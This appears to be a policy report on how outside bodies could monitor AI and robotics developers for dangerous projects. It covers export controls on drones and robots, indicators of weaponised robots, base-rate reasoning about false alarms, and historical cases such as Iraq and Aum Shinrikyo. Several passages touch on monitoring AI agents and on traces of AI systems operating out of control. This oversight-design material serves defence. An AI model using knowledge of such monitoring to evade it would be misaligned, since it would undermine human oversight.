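In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a biological institute in Leningrad, travelled to Paris on business and defected to Britain. His institute belonged to Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. Pasechnik told British intelligence that Biopreparat was also the centre of a very large programme to develop biological weapons, including plague that resisted antibiotics. The Soviet Union had joined the international ban on such weapons in the 1970s.

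Western governments already had suspicions about the programme, which had been running at Biopreparat for about fifteen years by then. An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 had looked like an accident at a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's buildings, but much of the equipment inside had legitimate uses. Pasechnik could explain what the scientists were trying to make, which nobody could see from outside.

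Pasechnik's information didn't end the programme by itself. British and American leaders raised it privately with the Soviet government, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied everything and kept them away from important equipment. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who had helped to deceive the visitors, defected in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed.

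Monitors of commercial AI worry about a case like Pasechnik's, in which an organisation with a respectable public purpose runs a dangerous project. But his case is a poor model for a reporting system, because he had to leave his country to speak safely, and thousands of people with some knowledge of the work never spoke out. The visits of 1991 also suggest that inspectors need the right to open doors even when an insider has told them where to look.

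### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on AI safety and alignment. In its first statement, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. Some of the alleged conduct concerned an outside organisation that evaluates models.

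The three gave their own account a week later. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says a manager told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but the manager gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

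Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that all three researchers deny being the source of a news article about security concerns at the company. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) describes a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies in which the three asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside assessors and warned that the dismissals would discourage others from speaking.

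OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. It announced those contracts the following month.

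The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its investigation, and a company may have good reasons for keeping a personnel file private. The researchers may not know everything that the investigation found. Both sides agree that communication with an outside evaluator was part of the dispute. That is troubling for embedded assessment whichever account is accurate, because an employee who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably say less to an assessor.

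The law gives such a conversation limited protection. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and METR is none of these. Korbak's internal warnings could be protected if the danger they described met the act's definition of catastrophic. He would still have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal. If he did, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

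Companies and legislators could remove much of the uncertainty. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An assessment agreement could also list the few subjects employees may not discuss, such as customer data, and let them talk about everything else. If a company dismissed someone who had spoken to an assessor, it could be required to explain its reasons in writing to an independent official with access to the evidence.

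## Tracking commercial robotics and drone research

An inspector at a language-model developer can start with the compute used in its latest training run, but robotics has no equivalent figure. A robot's danger depends on its body, its software and how it is used, and a small change to one of these can matter more than years of progress in the others. A soldier can turn a camera drone into a bomber by attaching a grenade and a release hook. Software that keeps a cyclist in frame in a sports video could also keep an attack drone pointed at a lorry.

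Purchase records don't help much in finding dangerous drone projects, because the parts are cheap and common. A small attack drone of the kind both sides fly in Ukraine costs about $500, and hobbyists who race drones buy similar motors, cameras and batteries. The software that steers an attack drone through the last few hundred metres runs on a small circuit board, and training it takes far less computing power than any legal threshold for AI models.

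There are also many companies to follow. China alone has more than 140 makers of humanoid robots, according to *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market* (Liu, 2026). They would fill over a third of the 400 places in the middle scheme, without counting any drone companies. Public sales figures are also rough. Estimates quoted in CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* imply that Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs, shipped at least a third of the world's humanoids in 2025. Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026) cites a market share of just under a fifth. The two estimates may cover different periods or products, but an official couldn't tell from them how many machines Unitree sells.

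### Seven indicators

The table lists seven things a monitor could look for in a robotics project.

| Indicator | Visible from outside? | Can a software update change it? | Common innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload and range | Mostly, from the body, battery and published specifications | Slightly, by lifting limits set in software | Delivery, farming |
| Navigation without a human or a satellite signal | Only in a demonstration | Yes | Work indoors or in tunnels |
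| Target recognition | The camera is visible, but what the software looks for isn't | Yes | Avoiding people, filming sport |
| Coordination of many machines | Only when they run together | Yes | Warehouses, light shows |
| Weapon mounts | Yes, once somebody has fitted one | No | Similar brackets hold tools and sensors |
| Military customers | Often, in contract notices | No | Transport, mine clearance |
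| Test sites | Often, from permits and images | No | Safety rules, need for space |

Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre explain in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* why the software is hard to check. A "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one, because an observer can see its sensors but not its algorithm. Even if an inspector read the code, the owner could install a different version after the visit.

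One proposal is that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could prohibit all armed small drones, including those with no intelligence. Several Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missile because it would have been harder to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. This method suits finished weapons better than commercial research, where the civilian and military versions may have the same body until someone fits the weapon.

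Lamberth and Scharre also discuss devices that would alert inspectors whenever the software changed, and chips that would hold approved code permanently. Both would be awkward for commercial robots. Companies update their software often, so inspectors would receive many alerts about routine fixes, and security flaws in permanent code could never be patched.

#### Trying the indicators on known machines

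The next table applies five of the indicators to typical products.

| Machine | Carries over 20 kg | Moves without a human or satellites | Recognises people or vehicles | Coordinates with many others | Carries a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Yes | Yes | Often, to avoid people | Yes | No |
| Crop-spraying drone | Yes | No | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Light-show drone | No | No | No | Yes, sometimes with thousands | No |
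| Guided attack drone in Ukraine | No | For the last few hundred metres | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Robot dog with a rifle | No | Partly | Depends on the software | Rarely | Yes |

Engineers want most of these abilities in any good robot, so an official who only counted the positive answers would rank the warehouse robot as the most dangerous machine. A weapon mount is far better evidence, but it appears late in a project because a workshop can add one in an afternoon.

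Target recognition is a more useful warning sign if the monitor also checks what the robot does next. A warehouse robot and a guided attack drone might use the same camera and recognition software, but the warehouse robot slows down or steers away when it recognises a person, while the drone flies towards them. Engineers have to write and test this homing behaviour, so a monitor with access to the code or the trials could find it before anyone attached explosives.

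### What the export-control lists cover

Governments already restrict exports of some drones and robots. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, describes the oldest of the relevant export control lists, which belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The MTCR is a voluntary arrangement among 35 states, set up in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

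MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) puts drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km in its highest category, and members should normally refuse to export them. Any other drone with a range of 300 km or more falls into a second category, whose exports officials judge case by case. The limits apply to both armed and unarmed drones, as Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* notes, so an exporter can't avoid them by promising a peaceful use.

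The definitions close some loopholes. Range means the longest one-way distance a drone can fly on a full tank, even if its radio link can't reach that far. A drone with fuel for 400 km and a radio that reaches 50 km therefore counts as a 400 km drone. Officials must also consider whether the owner could trade payload for range. A drone that carries 600 kg for 250 km might carry 500 kg for 300 km if the owner replaced some of the payload with fuel.

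A separate entry covers drones of any range that can fly autonomously or beyond the operator's sight and have spraying equipment that holds more than 20 litres. It reflects the fear of chemical and biological attack, but it also covers many farm drones. The software and technology entries under the same item apply only to the long-range systems, so an exporter may need a licence for a spraying drone but not, under that item, for the technology used to design it.

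These limits were not designed for small attack drones. A drone that carries 2 kg for 15 km has 1/250 of the payload and 1/20 of the range in the top category, but 250 of them can together carry 500 kg. Their range also matters little if someone drives them to the target. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 small drones in lorries and launched them at air bases inside Russia, including one more than 4,000 km from Ukraine.

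The Wassenaar Arrangement, a larger group of states, keeps a list of dual-use goods and a separate munitions list. It aims to promote openness about transfers and prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and related goods, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The entry for robots has long covered machines built for explosive surroundings, intense radiation or very high altitude, which excludes ordinary humanoid and warehouse robots.

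The drone entry depends mainly on endurance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) gives the American version. It covers drones designed to fly beyond the operator's sight if they can stay up for an hour, or for 30 minutes if they can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian market, rates its Mavic 3 for 46 minutes and winds of about 43 km/h. On those figures, the Mavic 3, one of the most widely used drones in the Ukraine war, falls just below the wind threshold.

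In January 2026 the bureau relaxed its drone export rules because consumer products now had abilities that had once given armies an advantage. Exporters no longer need a licence to send drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members. They can also send some long-range cargo and spraying drones to closer allies without an individual licence, though they must still notify and report. The bureau expects 30 fewer licence applications a year. Each application would have told officials about a buyer, so they will lose some information, but not much.

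Both lists have the same two gaps as tools for monitoring research. They exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, so they don't apply to a published paper on drone swarms. Like the export controls on AI chips, they also don't cover domestic sales.

### American restrictions on foreign drones and robots

The United States also controls imports. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them, and it refuses new authorisations for anything on its Covered List of security risks. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes how the commission moved from listing particular companies to listing whole product categories. The commission barred new foreign-produced drones and their critical components in December 2025 and new foreign-produced mobile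 robots in July 2026.

The robot rule has a detailed definition, set out in Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*. The machine must:

- move on the ground and operate at a distance from its human operator;
- weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station;
- have a sensor that perceives its surroundings and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second;
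- run software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

The definition leaves out aircraft, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed factory arms. A robot assembled in the United States still counts as "foreign-produced" unless more than 65 per cent of its components by cost are American.

None of these tests measures whether the robot could hurt anyone. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* points out that the rule covers robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. The rule does not cover an American robot dog carrying a rifle. Officials wrote the rule to deal with spying, sabotage and dependence on foreign suppliers, so it would be unfair to judge it as a system for finding dangerous research.

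The security evidence behind the rule still matters to a monitor. The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a flaw that gave researchers complete control of several Unitree models and could spread to nearby machines over Bluetooth. In another case, a researcher could reach the cameras, microphones and floor plans of thousands of household robots. An attacker might therefore assemble a large group of robots that their maker never meant to work together. A monitor should ask every large manufacturer how many machines one person could command through its update system.

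Models the FCC had already authorised can stay on sale. A waiver lasting until at least January 2029 lets their makers send updates that fix security flaws or keep the models compatible with other systems. The waiver doesn't mention updates that add new abilities, but someone would have to examine an update closely to know whether it added any.

Officials learn most from companies that ask for an exemption. According to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*, these companies must disclose their owners, supply chains and manufacturing operations, and provide a plan to move production to the United States. Husqvarna, the Swedish maker of robotic lawnmowers, received an approval in September 2026. The Department of War, which judges the robot applications, now has useful information about Husqvarna but may know much less about a robotics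 laboratory at an American university.

### Civilian machines in war

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that civilian products can become weapons on a large scale. From the first months of the full-scale invasion in 2022, soldiers on both sides used DJI's camera drones to find targets and drop grenades. DJI suspended business in both countries that April, but resellers kept supplying the front. Ukrainian workshops then built attack drones from racing-drone parts and turned large drones of the type used on farms into night bombers. The government set a target of one million small attack drones for 2024 and announced that manufacturers had passed it.

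The software came from civilian research too. Lorenz Meier began work on PX4, an autopilot, as a student in Zurich because he wanted a drone to navigate by camera. PX4 became one of the most common open-source autopilots for commercial drones. Auterion, the company he co-founded, said in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. The kits let a manually piloted drone follow its target through the final approach, even if jamming cuts off the pilot.

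A monitor who had flagged Meier's student project would have been more than fifteen years early, and would probably have flagged hundreds of other student projects that led nowhere. A much better time to ask questions was when Auterion decided to sell a module that homes in on targets. That decision was also public, because the company advertised the module.

Legged robots have a much thinner military record. In 2021 the American company Ghost Robotics displayed a robot dog carrying a rifle made by another company. US Marines tested a rocket launcher on what appeared to be a Unitree robot dog in 2023, and Chinese soldiers showed a rifle on a similar machine during an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024. Ukrainian troops have also tried robot dogs for reconnaissance. These demonstrations and small trials don't show that such machines are useful in battle. The evidence for humanoids is weaker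 still, although at least one American start-up, Foundation, openly promotes its humanoid for military work.

### The 2022 pledge by six robot makers

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to weaponise their own advanced mobile robots or the software for them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look into technical features that might reduce the risk. They didn't object to the existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

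Buyers and employees could hold the companies to their public pledge, but it created no auditor, reporting duty or penalty. Ghost Robotics never signed it. Open Robotics maintained free software that anyone could download, so it had few customers to review, and the US Army had already funded a military version of the software.

Unitree has attracted the most suspicion since then. Soldiers from two countries have apparently put weapons on its robots, and the company has denied selling to the Chinese military. The Pentagon recently added Unitree to its list of companies that it says have ties to China's armed forces or aid them, which Beijing disputes. Nvidia, Unitree's partner on a new humanoid, said that Unitree's biggest customers are American academic and research institutions, according to Reuters. Armies can buy robot dogs through resellers, so a photograph of an armed one doesn't prove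 that its maker broke the pledge, and robots can end up armed even if every signatory keeps it.

Liu reports that Chinese companies took the top five places, and six of the top ten, in a July 2026 ranking of humanoid robot start-ups by LexisNexis, a legal research company. The ranking measures the strength of the companies' patents, which is weak evidence of who buys their robots. A military university's purchase record that lists the model and the task would be much better evidence of a military link.

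A promising safeguard would let the maker remotely disable a robot that somebody has armed. But this requires the kind of remote access that American officials cite as a reason to keep foreign robots out. The maker could reduce that concern by allowing remote shutdown but not remote steering or camera access, though a hostile government could still order the maker to switch off every robot in a customer's factory.

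### A warehouse-robot company wins a defence contract

Suppose a company sells wheeled robots that carry 300 kg around warehouses. Its researchers publish a paper in which 60 of the robots divide up work without a central computer and keep going when the radio network fails. Eight months later, a public notice shows that the army will pay the company $4 million for "autonomous resupply".

An outside monitor can count four of the seven indicators: a heavy payload, navigation without satellites, coordination and a military customer. Almost any good warehouse robot has the first three. Warehouse owners also have an ordinary reason to want the new method, because a central computer that fails can halt work throughout the building.

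At the $457,000 per staff member used earlier, the $4 million contract pays for about nine people for a year. That is probably not enough to develop a new weapon, but it is enough to adapt a robot to rough ground. It would also be enough to connect the robots to a weapon that another company had already built, so the monitor has a reason to ask questions, though not to raise an alarm.

The monitoring body should question the army first, because the army wrote the contract and an official can call it without troubling the company. If the work is secret, the monitoring body will need staff with security clearance. After speaking to the army, it can ask the company any remaining questions.

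| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What must the company deliver? | Robots that move supplies between depots | A vehicle with an unspecified "mission payload" |
| What has it trained the software to recognise? | Pallets, obstacles, people to avoid | Enemy vehicles, or people by their clothing |
| What does a robot do when it recognises a person? | Slows, stops or steers away | Follows or approaches |
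| What happens when the radio fails? | It finishes the delivery or returns | It may choose a new target |
| Has anyone asked for a weapon mount or firing connection? | No, and the design files contain none | Yes, or a partner company handles that part |
| Who else will receive the software? | The army, for this project | Resellers or unnamed partners |

No single worrying answer would prove much. A robot that follows a soldier might just be carrying their equipment, and an unspecified payload may mean that the army hasn't decided whether the robot will carry water or ammunition. But a robot that both approaches strangers and has a firing connection would be hard to explain as a delivery vehicle.

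An inspector could check several of the answers in one day at the test site by placing dummies in the robots' path, switching off the radio and watching how the robots respond. The inspector should also record a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. On a later visit, an inspector could then check whether the company was still using the version that passed.

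The monitor could clear the company if the contract covered only transport, the code contained no homing behaviour, the robots passed the trial and nobody had asked for a weapon connection. The monitor should then record these findings, close the file and tell the company. The file should be reopened for a contract for a different task or a new version that enables the robots to pursue people or vehicles, but not for routine updates.

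If the army did want an armed robot, buying one could still be legal. The monitor would then ask how many robots one operator could send out, whether a person had to approve each attack, and how the company would stop the software from reaching other buyers.

A foreign company would leave different records. ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots, received its American exemption in September 2026, so officials should already know who owns it and where its parts come from. But the required disclosures listed by Steptoe do not cover what the company's robots do when they recognise a person.

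## Telling a real warning from a false alarm

A warehouse-robot company can match four of the seven robotics indicators without doing anything dangerous. Harmless projects like this company's vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so a monitoring body that rarely misjudges a project can still be wrong about most of the projects it flags.

### Base rates: a worked example

The base rate is the share of monitored projects that are dangerous. Nobody knows it for AI and robotics, so every number in this example is an assumption. Suppose a broad scheme covers 20,000 projects, of which 5 are dangerous. Officials screen them all with a test that detects 90 per cent of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones.

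On average, the screen catches 4.5 of the 5 dangerous projects (5 × 0.9) and flags about 400 of the 19,995 harmless ones (19,995 × 0.02). Only about 1 alarm in 90 is real, even though the screen sounds very accurate.

Now suppose that a narrow scheme covers 200 projects at the dozen frontier developers, including 4 of the 5 dangerous ones. On average, the same test catches 3.6 dangerous projects and flags about 4 harmless ones, so nearly half the alarms are real.

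Governments have the same problem when they use lie detectors to look for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of 10,000 employees, 20 of whom are serious security violators. A test set to catch 16 of the 20 would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, even if it were more accurate than real polygraphs are likely to be. The council found that the ratio of false alarms to correct ones depended far more on the base rate, the share of violators among those tested, than on the test's accuracy.

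Covering fewer projects makes each alarm more trustworthy only if the smaller group has a higher base rate. In the example, the base rate rises from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 50. If officials instead picked 200 of the 20,000 projects at random, they would get about four alarms, each still with only a 1 in 90 chance of being real. The US Energy Department narrowed its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. That made a failed test more meaningful only if the employees it kept on the list were more likely to be security risks than those it dropped.

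The error rates in the example are as uncertain as the base rate. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their successors) lack agreed evaluation methods. If the screen wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless projects instead of 2, the broad scheme would produce 1,000 false alarms, and about 1 alarm in 220 would be real.

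A monitoring body could at least put rough limits on the base rate. For spies, the National Research Council suggested starting with the 139 known cases from 1940 to 1994 and adding estimates of those that agencies had kept secret or never caught. The monitoring body could start with the AI incidents of 2026, add similar estimates, and give a range instead of a single figure.

### What a second check adds

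Officials can examine each alarm again before they do anything drastic. Suppose a follow-up check confirms 80 per cent of the true alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the screen's.

| Average results | Broad scheme | Narrow scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Projects covered | 20,000 | 200 |
| Dangerous projects covered | 5 | 4 |
| True alarms after the screen | 4.5 | 3.6 |
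| False alarms after the screen | 400 | 3.9 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.1 per cent | 48 per cent |
| True alarms after the follow-up | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| False alarms after the follow-up | 20 | 0.2 |
| Share of remaining alarms that are real | 15 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Covered dangerous projects missed | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The follow-up makes the broad scheme's alarms much more believable, but it also means that more dangerous projects are missed. The screen alone misses an average of 0.5 of the 5 dangerous projects, and the two checks together miss 1.4.

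With only the screen, the narrow scheme catches 3.6 dangerous projects, the same number as the broad scheme with both checks, and raises 8 alarms instead of 404. This is a good argument for the narrow scheme, but it depends on the assumption that four of the five dangerous projects are at the listed companies. If only two were, the narrow scheme would catch 1.8.

#### Evidence that counts only once

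Before any test, the odds that a project in the broad scheme is dangerous are 5 to 19,995, or about 1 to 4,000. An alarm from the screen multiplies those odds by 45 (90 per cent divided by 2 per cent), which gives about 1 to 89. Passing the follow-up multiplies them by 16 (80 divided by 5), which gives about 1 to 5.6.

Officials can multiply the numbers like this only if the checks are independent. Suppose the screen flags a company because a supplier's records show an enormous purchase of chips, and the person following up reads the same records. If the supplier typed an extra zero, both checks will be wrong. The follow-up might then pass 90 per cent of the true alarms but also half of the false ones, which multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by only 1.8. About 200 false alarms would remain, and only 1 alarm in 50 would be real.

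An analyst can easily count the same evidence twice. Bollinger and colleagues list user-published conversations and suspiciously thorough output as separate traces of an AI system out of control. If an analyst finds both in one published conversation, they have only one source, which a user could have faked.

The people who judge the evidence should also work separately. The National Research Council warned that if polygraph examiners see earlier examiners' results, they will probably agree more often but reach a less accurate final decision.

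#### Analyst hours

If an analyst needs 40 hours to follow up on each alarm, the broad scheme's 404 alarms take about 16,200 hours, or a year's work for ten people. The narrow scheme's alarms take 300 hours, less than a fifth of one person's working year.

A full inspection takes far longer, an assumed 500 hours per project. Inspecting all 404 flagged projects would occupy about 126 people, while inspecting only the 24 that remain flagged after the follow-up would occupy 7. The broad scheme could manage the larger number, since its review of declarations already needs thousands of staff. It is harder to justify putting 400 harmless projects under suspicion.

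### From a signal to action

Since most alarms may be false, a monitoring body should require stronger evidence for each more intrusive step. The sequence below is one reasonable design.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the signal | A date, a source and a description, however weak the signal | The analyst who receives it |
| 2. Seek an innocent explanation | A match with an indicator, or a fact that doesn't fit what officials know about the project | Another analyst, who hasn't seen a colleague's opinion |
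| 3. Ask the company | At least one fact that the likeliest innocent explanation doesn't cover | The team leader |
| 4. Seek independent evidence | No answer, or an answer that conflicts with other records or that nobody can check | The head of investigations |
| 5. Inspect | Two sources that don't depend on each other, and a specific question to settle | A senior official outside the team, and a judge if the company refuses |
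| 6. Act | Direct evidence such as code, logs or test results | The head of the body, who gives written reasons that the company can appeal against |

California's incident reports already record some signals. The legal text on CounselStack requires each report to contain the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A monitoring body should also record the original source of each piece of information, so that analysts can later see whether two signals share a source. Ziosi and colleagues note that how California should sort these reports by urgency is still an open question.

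In step 2, the analyst should write down the most likely innocent explanation and a fact that would show whether it is true. If a company has suddenly bought thousands of chips, for example, it might be starting a cloud business, and the fact to look for might be a list of paying customers.

Each step also needs a deadline. The National Research Council cites a commission's finding that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in effect suspended, some for years, which devastated morale. A company under permanent suspicion could similarly lose staff and investors even if it had done nothing wrong. Thirty days seems reasonable for the first three steps. The team leader must then either close the file or take it further.

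Two situations justify a different order. If harm seems imminent, officials may have to act before they are sure, so they should choose something temporary, such as asking the company to disconnect a group of AI agents from the internet for 72 hours. And if the project may be hostile, officials should look for independent evidence before they contact the company, because a question also serves as a warning. (The section on researchers' rights covers the legal limits on searches.)

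### Iraq's undeclared programme

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to check the nuclear material Iraq had declared. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA* (2002) says Iraq was "outwardly in full compliance" with its obligations.

The Washington Institute reports that after the war, inspectors found thirty sites with nuclear activities, although Iraq had declared nuclear material at only one of them. Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022) describes a parallel system for producing nuclear material, close to the installations that inspectors had been visiting. Photographs in the IAEA Bulletin (1992) show the site of a planned enrichment complex at Ash Sharqat and huge magnet parts for calutrons, machines that use magnetism to separate the uranium needed for a bomb.

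The earlier inspections had checked only whether the declared material was still where Iraq said it was. Even a correct finding revealed almost nothing about the other buildings. The six steps would not have helped either, unless somebody had recorded signals from outside the declared inventory.

Such signals existed in Iraq's case. The IAEA later argued that it would have known more about Iraq's intentions if it had combined a wider declaration with information from other states and the many open sources of the late 1980s. It also claimed that the stronger inspection powers it gained afterwards would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. Both claims were made with hindsight, and Iraq might have moved the work elsewhere. But the Tuwaitha claim is convincing, because inspectors were already travelling to the site. A safeguards veteran interviewed by PNNL,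 an American national laboratory, also concluded that inspectors must look for undeclared activities at the places they already know about.

AI inspectors could make the same mistake by checking a company's reported training run and ignoring the cluster in the next hall. They should sometimes pick a building or a group of chips that the company hasn't mentioned and ask what it is for.

Officials can learn more by asking when the other side wants to be believed. South Africa, which had secretly dismantled its nuclear weapons, invited the IAEA to visit every site connected with them, according to Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections. Iraqi authorities, who had lost a war, denied an inspection team access to sites in June 1991.

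### The aluminium tubes of 2002

Eleven years later, the United States made the opposite mistake. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and authorities intercepted a shipment in Jordan in 2001. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. They pointed to the strong alloy and the unusually precise dimensions.

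There was a non-nuclear explanation for the tubes. Iraq already made 81-millimetre artillery rockets from tubes of the same alloy and diameter. Centrifuge specialists at the US Energy Department thought rockets were the more likely use, and the State Department's intelligence bureau also rejected the nuclear explanation. Even so, a national intelligence estimate in October 2002 adopted the CIA's view, but recorded the disagreement. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the tubes to the UN Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion.

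The suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme before. But Iraq would have bought the tubes for its rockets anyway, so the purchase should have changed the odds of a nuclear programme very little. An analyst following step 2 would have compared the tubes with the rockets and found that the innocent explanation fit. Several other agencies also supported the CIA's view, which made it look well confirmed. But they were judging the same tubes, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than the same number of independent findings.

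Mohamed ElBaradei, the former head of the IAEA, recalls in *The Age of Deception* that his inspectors followed up every intelligence lead they received and found nothing. On 27 January 2003 he told the Security Council that they had so far found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, though he wasn't yet ready to clear Iraq. Critics attacked him for this, treating circumstantial possibilities as proof. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no revived programme, and a Senate inquiry in 2004 agreed with the Energy Department that the aluminium tubes Iraq had sought were for rockets.

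#### A hundred reports from one informant

Powell also told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Much of this came from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence passed on about a hundred reports based on what he said, but did not let American officials question him properly before the war. In 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up.

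A hundred reports from one source may look like overwhelming evidence in a database, so step 1 should record each report's original source. Under step 5, Curveball's reports would have counted as a single source, and investigators would have needed another that didn't depend on him.

### Aum Shinrikyo's purchases

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring thousands. The case is a useful comparison for commercial monitoring because the cult bought the ingredients for the sarin through shell chemical companies (Los Angeles Times, 2001). Most of the early signals below come from *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), an inquiry into the attack by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The last two come from an account by the Foreign Correspondents' Club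 of Japan (FCCJ).

| Date | Signal | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1993 | The cult asks for a laser measuring system that can also measure plutonium | An American supplier | The supplier contacts export authorities and makes no sale |
| September 1993 | Cult members fly in with hydrochloric acid, some of it in containers marked as hand soap | Australian customs | Officials seize the chemicals, and two members pay fines of about $1,750 each |
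| June 1994 | Sarin kills seven people in the city of Matsumoto | Police | Suspicion falls on a former chemical salesman |
| July 1994 | A strong odour spreads near the cult's compound, reportedly killing plants | Local residents | Police go to the compound, but the cult refuses them entry |
| Autumn 1994 | Anonymous letters link the cult to Matsumoto | Journalists | Press suspicion grows |
| January 1995 | A newspaper reports sarin residue in soil beside a cult building | Anyone who reads the front page | Police raid the cult only in March |

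Many of these events have an innocent explanation when taken alone. The two men fined in Australia said they needed the acid for gold mining, and a mining company might well need it. The air filters and chemistry software that suppliers sold the cult have plenty of ordinary uses. But the signals came from separate sources in several countries, so together they should have made a dangerous project seem much more likely. No single office seems to have had all of them on file.

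A false alarm can harm an innocent person, as it did the former chemical salesman in Matsumoto. Investigators believed he had accidentally released the gas while mixing weedkiller at home, but according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, none of the compounds in his house could have caused the poisoning. A chemist could have established this in step 2, and the police could have spent more time on other suspects.

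The clearest missed opportunity came in July 1994. Two weeks after a nerve gas attack in another city, police knew of a strange odour near a cult with a history of kidnapping complaints. When the cult turned them away, they did not pursue the matter. Under the six steps, the refusal would have led investigators to look for independent evidence, such as soil samples from outside the fence. If the samples showed traces of sarin, a senior official could have asked a judge for a warrant.

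The visit still had an effect. The inquiry found that the cult apparently destroyed the truck it had used in Matsumoto because it feared the police would find it. Destroying the truck may have saved lives, since the cult had to use a cruder method in Tokyo, but it also removed evidence. In March, the cult learned that police were about to search its buildings and attacked the subway to disrupt the police. These are strong reasons not to warn a hostile group before officials are ready to act.

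By the time of the March sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, police lacked speed more than information. They already suspected chemical weapons. Olson (1999) notes that the Tokyo force received military protective gear the week before the attack, and that police were raiding the cult's buildings within 48 hours after it. Olson had predicted in January that the next sarin attack would be in the Tokyo subway.

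Earlier pressure might have worked even without a full investigation. Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) interviewed former leaders of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* and found that policing was very lax, but that even occasional police action, or the expectation of it, badly disrupted the cult's work on chemical and biological weapons. A visit or a direct question can therefore delay a dangerous project even if it uncovers nothing.

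Officials may also have found the truth hard to believe. The Senate investigators warned that their own findings "may initially sound farfetched". Dangerous projects are rare, which is a good reason to doubt a single strange report but not to keep doubting after several independent ones.

### Auditing the monitor

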